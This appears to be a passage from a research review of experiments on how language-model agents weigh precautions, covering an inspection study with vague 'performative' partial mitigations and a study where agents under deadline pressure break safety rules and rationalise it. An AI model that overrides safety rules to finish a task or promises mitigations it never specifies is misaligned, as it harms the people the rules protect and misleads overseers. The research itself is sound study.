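The probability of a problem made surprisingly little difference to whether the models inspected. Suppose that every problem would cause a failure and that inspecting would let the model cancel in time. Inspecting then saves an average of 15 points if a problem is 10 per cent likely and 105 if it is 70 per cent likely. If each inspection uses 30 points, a model maximising its points should skip it in the first case and inspect in the second. Yet each model cited expected value in 92 to 100 per cent of its explanations for inspecting.

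To find out what changed the models' choices, Tafveez altered one feature at a time in selected cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Removing the cost made the models inspect in 91 to 100 per cent of these cases, and raising the severity did so in 79 to 100 per cent. Raising the probability to 70 per cent changed 66 per cent of Opus's decisions, but only 30 per cent of Sonnet's, 19 per cent of GPT-5.5's and 9 per cent of o3's, even though the higher probability appeared in more than 90 per cent of Sonnet's explanations. Replacing scattered background records with a report that the model could look for changed 48 to 80 per cent of decisions, but this change appeared in only 20 to 68 per cent of the models' explanations.

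Tafveez chose the cases to show what can change a decision, so these percentages don't measure how often that happens in general. The labelling of the explanations also favoured expected value, because that label took precedence whenever a model made a comparison. But the gap between what Sonnet mentioned and what changed its decisions does not depend on those labels.

After inspecting, the models could cancel, proceed or take a partial measure. Tafveez classed a partial measure as "performative" if the explanation acknowledged the problem but gave no concrete way to deal with it. This applied to 94 per cent of partial measures for o3, 91 per cent for GPT-5.5, 64 per cent for Opus and 20 per cent for Sonnet. In a typical example, o3's explanation promised a quick partial mitigation and a full patch after launch, but gave no details of the mitigation.

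The results show that the models often gave vague plans, but not that the plans would have failed or that these measures were only for show. The models wrote just three to five sentences and did not carry out any measure. For minor problems with a patch available, the test counted a partial measure as correct. An AI model assigned the labels, and it agreed with one human annotator in 81 per cent of a sample of cases but with another in only 68 per cent.

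### Rules that get in the way of the task

In *ShutdownMod*, the models only had to stop in order to comply. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studies agents that can't both obey a safety rule and complete their task, a conflict it calls "agentic pressure". This pressure may come from a shortage of time or money, tools that keep failing, or a user who insists that the matter is urgent.

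In a preliminary study, Jiang and Tang had agents plan trips over more than 50 steps, or gave them tools that sometimes returned errors. Under both conditions, the agents satisfied fewer of their constraints, even though nobody asked them to break any. Compliance fell more for explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones. Long tasks and faulty tools also make mistakes more likely, so this study alone doesn't show that the agents deliberately traded safety for success.

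Jiang and Tang's main experiments put a safety rule in conflict with the user's task. For example, a rule forbids flying, but the user has a deadline that can be met only by air. In some cases no plan satisfies both, and the agent should refuse. Jiang and Tang report that agents under pressure sacrifice safety to complete the task. They also report that stronger reasoning makes this worse because the agents construct justifications for breaking the rule, such as that the rule is flexible or that the violation is necessary to help the user. They call this a shift from reasoning to rationalisation, but acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

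A refusal in such a case achieves the purpose of the rule, which is to prevent whatever harm flying would do. It can look futile because it does nothing to get the traveller there on time.

### How to test responses to futility

Asking models about a decision problem is easier than observing how they act in one. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable models tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory. Those answers don't show whether an agent would maintain a safeguard because it expects its copies to do the same.

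Neither Tafveez nor Biyani and colleagues varied the chance that a precaution would work. Tafveez came closest, by taking cases in which a model had proceeded or taken a partial measure and making the problem harder to mitigate. All four models then cancelled the deployment in every case tested. They chose a stronger precaution when a weaker one became less effective, but the scenario gave them that option.

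A direct test could vary only the chance that a precaution works. Suppose an agent is about to move a database, with a 20 per cent risk of losing data worth 100 points. It can first make a backup for 2 points, and the chance that the backup can be restored is 0, 1, 5, 20, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the scenario. The backup is worth making if that chance is above 10 per cent. An agent that skips it at 20 per cent because it will probably fail is giving up a worthwhile precaution, while one that makes it at 0 per cent may be following a rule without considering what the backup can achieve.

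Stated probabilities had little effect in Tafveez's experiment, so some agents should instead see a log in which 20 of the last 100 backups worked. Others should see a log in which the agent itself abandoned 80 of the 100 backups and the other 20 all worked. The success rate is the same in both logs, but an agent with the second log can make the backup work by finishing it. If both groups skip the backup equally often, the second group is probably treating its own past choices as equipment faults.
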